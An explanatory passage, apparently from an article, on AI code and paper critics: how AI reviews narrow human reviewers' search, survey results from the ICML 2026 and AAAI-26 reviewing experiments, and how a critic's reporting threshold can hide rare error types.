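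If developers had kept all of GPT-4's correct findings and searched for the rest as well as they did alone, they would have found about 71% of the problems (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). That figure would be lower if people and GPT-4 tended to find the same easy problems, but other results also suggest that the developers searched less widely. When they started from the AI review, they reported more problems, but their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 when they worked alone. The extra problems were mostly minor, and the AI review saved no time.

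A current critic would give developers a better starting point than GPT-4, which is now old. But reviewers who concentrate on the lines a critic flags will still be less likely to find the errors it misses. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques likewise kept or deleted its comments more often than they added their own.

The two experiments may have had different results because developers who see one comment still have most of the reviewing to do, while a full review can make the job look finished. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. The reviewer could then look again for the types of error it brings to mind, which would keep the benefit of a reminder but require a second reading.

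A rule against looking at AI reviews first may not be enough, because reviewers may break it. In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML randomly assigned reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy of limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. Neither policy allowed reviewers to ask a model for criticisms, so the trial doesn't show how AI critiques affect human judgement. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the limited policy reported a forbidden use. A code review tool can enforce the rule by hiding the critic's comments until the reviewer has finished, though it can't stop someone from consulting another model.

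#### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase. Each AI review was clearly labeled, included no score and appeared alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses about AI and human reviews.

In 46.6% of responses, reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and in 49.4% they agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, but also thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

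Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Many of the reviews may have contained nothing decisive, but a critic can also find an error without persuading anyone to act on it. The survey was voluntary and collected opinions, so it doesn't show how many errors the AI reviews caught. It also didn't measure whether people searched less carefully because an AI review was available.

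### When a critic stays silent on purpose

A deployed critic may detect a possible error and still not report it. Trębacz and colleagues can instruct OpenAI's code reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. They chose a setting that favours precision.

Their formula for the value of a comment shows how this can keep a critic from reporting rare types of error. Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching the error saves an hour. A comment about a crash that is 80% likely to be right saves an expected 41 minutes (48 − 5 − 2). A comment about a race condition that is 15% likely to be right loses an expected 4.5 minutes (9 − 5 − 8.5), so the critic should leave it out. A critic will often be less certain about error types it rarely saw in training, so a single threshold for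 all comments will exclude comments about those types most often.

The threshold should depend on how much harm an error can do. With these figures, a comment that could save an hour is worth making if it is at least 21% likely to be right. For a comment that could save ten hours by catching a security hole, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. Trębacz and colleagues let teams change the balance through instructions stored with their code, so a team could ask for even doubtful comments about permissions while keeping the stricter setting for everything else. The team could send those doubtful comments to a security specialist instead of to every author.

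A developer can test whether the reporting threshold is causing a blind spot by running the critic on planted errors with instructions to report everything. If the critic then reports the type of error it had been missing, it can detect that type and needs a different threshold rather than more training.

Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a critic that helps train other models than from one that reviews code for people. In training, the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and no person has to read each comment. They warn that using the same critic for both jobs could make it worse at each.

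OpenAI's reviewer makes no comment on 64% of the changes written entirely by the company's cloud coding agent. Some of these changes are sound, but others may contain errors that the critic missed or detected with too little confidence to report. Trębacz and colleagues have seen fewer changes that later need bug fixes, but they warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. A tool could reduce this risk by listing the error types it seldom catches beside its "no problems found" message.
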